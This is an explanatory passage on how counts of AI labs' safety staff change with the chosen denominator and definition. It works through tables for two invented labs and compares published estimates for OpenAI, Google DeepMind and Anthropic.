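The lab's 60 alignment and interpretability researchers are 1.3% of its 4,500 employees but 5% of its 1,200 research staff. Dividing by research staff instead of all employees makes every share 3.75 times as large. The share of employees is more useful for understanding how the lab spends its payroll, and the share of research staff is more useful for understanding what its researchers work on.

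The lower rows of the last column are not valid shares, because most of the people they add aren't research staff. If the first three groups are the only ones inside the research department, the highest valid share is 150 out of 1,200, or 12.5%.

The matching denominator for the broadest count, 500 people, is all 4,500 employees. Adding the other 350 people to the denominator behind the 41.7% lowers the figure to 32% (500 out of 1,550). That still overstates the share, because the denominator includes the lab's policy and security staff but leaves out its salespeople, lawyers and product managers.

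Mixing the narrowest and broadest choices can produce very different shares. The largest share in the table, 41.7%, is about 31 times the smallest, 1.3%. The choice of denominator, which newspaper headlines often leave out, accounts for more than a threefold difference on its own.

Some critics prefer to compare safety researchers with capabilities researchers. Doubtful cases affect this ratio more than they affect safety researchers' share of the total, because reclassifying someone changes both sides of the ratio. Suppose each of the 1,200 research staff works on either safety or capabilities. If the 50 post-training staff with alignment titles count as capabilities researchers, there are 100 safety researchers and 1,100 capabilities researchers, or one for every 11. If they count as safety researchers, there are 150 and 1,050, or one for every seven.

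The share of a company's employees who work on safety also falls when it hires people for jobs unrelated to research. Mentat mentions a March 2026 report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff that year. If the invented lab doubled to 9,000 employees by hiring only sales and support staff, its 60 alignment and interpretability researchers would fall from 1.3% to 0.7% of employees but remain 5% of research staff. A critic could reasonably say the company had become more commercial, but not that it had moved researchers away from safety.

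### Two labs that swap places

Applying one definition consistently isn't enough to compare companies, because they employ different mixtures of people. Call the lab in the previous table Lab A. Lab B has 90 alignment and interpretability researchers, but most of its other groups are smaller than Lab A's, and its broadest count is only 250 people.

| Last group included | Lab A | Lab B | Larger |
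|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 60 | 90 | B |
| Evaluation and red-team researchers | 100 | 120 | B |
| Post-training staff with alignment titles | 150 | 140 | A |
| Safeguards engineers | 220 | 180 | A |
| Trust and safety | 340 | 200 | A |
| Policy | 390 | 220 | A |
| Security | 500 | 250 | A |

Lab B has 50% more safety researchers than Lab A under the narrowest rule, but Lab A has twice as many as Lab B under the broadest. Two analysts who each applied one of these rules fairly to both labs would reach opposite conclusions about which lab employs more. The ranking changes when post-training staff with alignment titles are counted, although their work might mostly make models more useful. Lab A has 50 of them and Lab B has 20.

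Ranking the labs by share of employees can change the order again. If Lab B has 2,000 employees, its share is 4.5% on the narrowest rule and 12.5% on the broadest, compared with 1.3% and 11.1% at Lab A. Lab B then has the larger share on every row of the table, although it has fewer safety staff on five of the seven. If Lab B has more than 2,250 employees, Lab A has the larger share on the broadest rule. A reader who sees only "Lab A leads on safety staffing" can't tell which of these comparisons the writer made.

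Different definitions may explain why published counts rank the labs differently. In McAleese's estimates, OpenAI comes last of the three largest, with 15 FTEs against 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. If Olson's total included the roughly 200 people that Mentat mentions at OpenAI, the company would have had more safety staff than Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. The two counts are only six months apart, so hiring is unlikely to explain such a move from last to first, but a broader definition that included trust and safety staff easily would.

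*How much of AI labs research is safety* compares companies by the share of their published research that concerns safety, rather than by headcount. It finds that OpenAI does much better than its reputation and is improving. Google DeepMind is improving slightly, but publishes a lot about applications and experimental capabilities, which lowers its share even if it produces plenty of safety research. The differences between the companies may be partly due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. Publication counts also reflect little of the work of account reviewers or security engineers, so OpenAI's good result can't come from the groups that enlarge its broad headcount.
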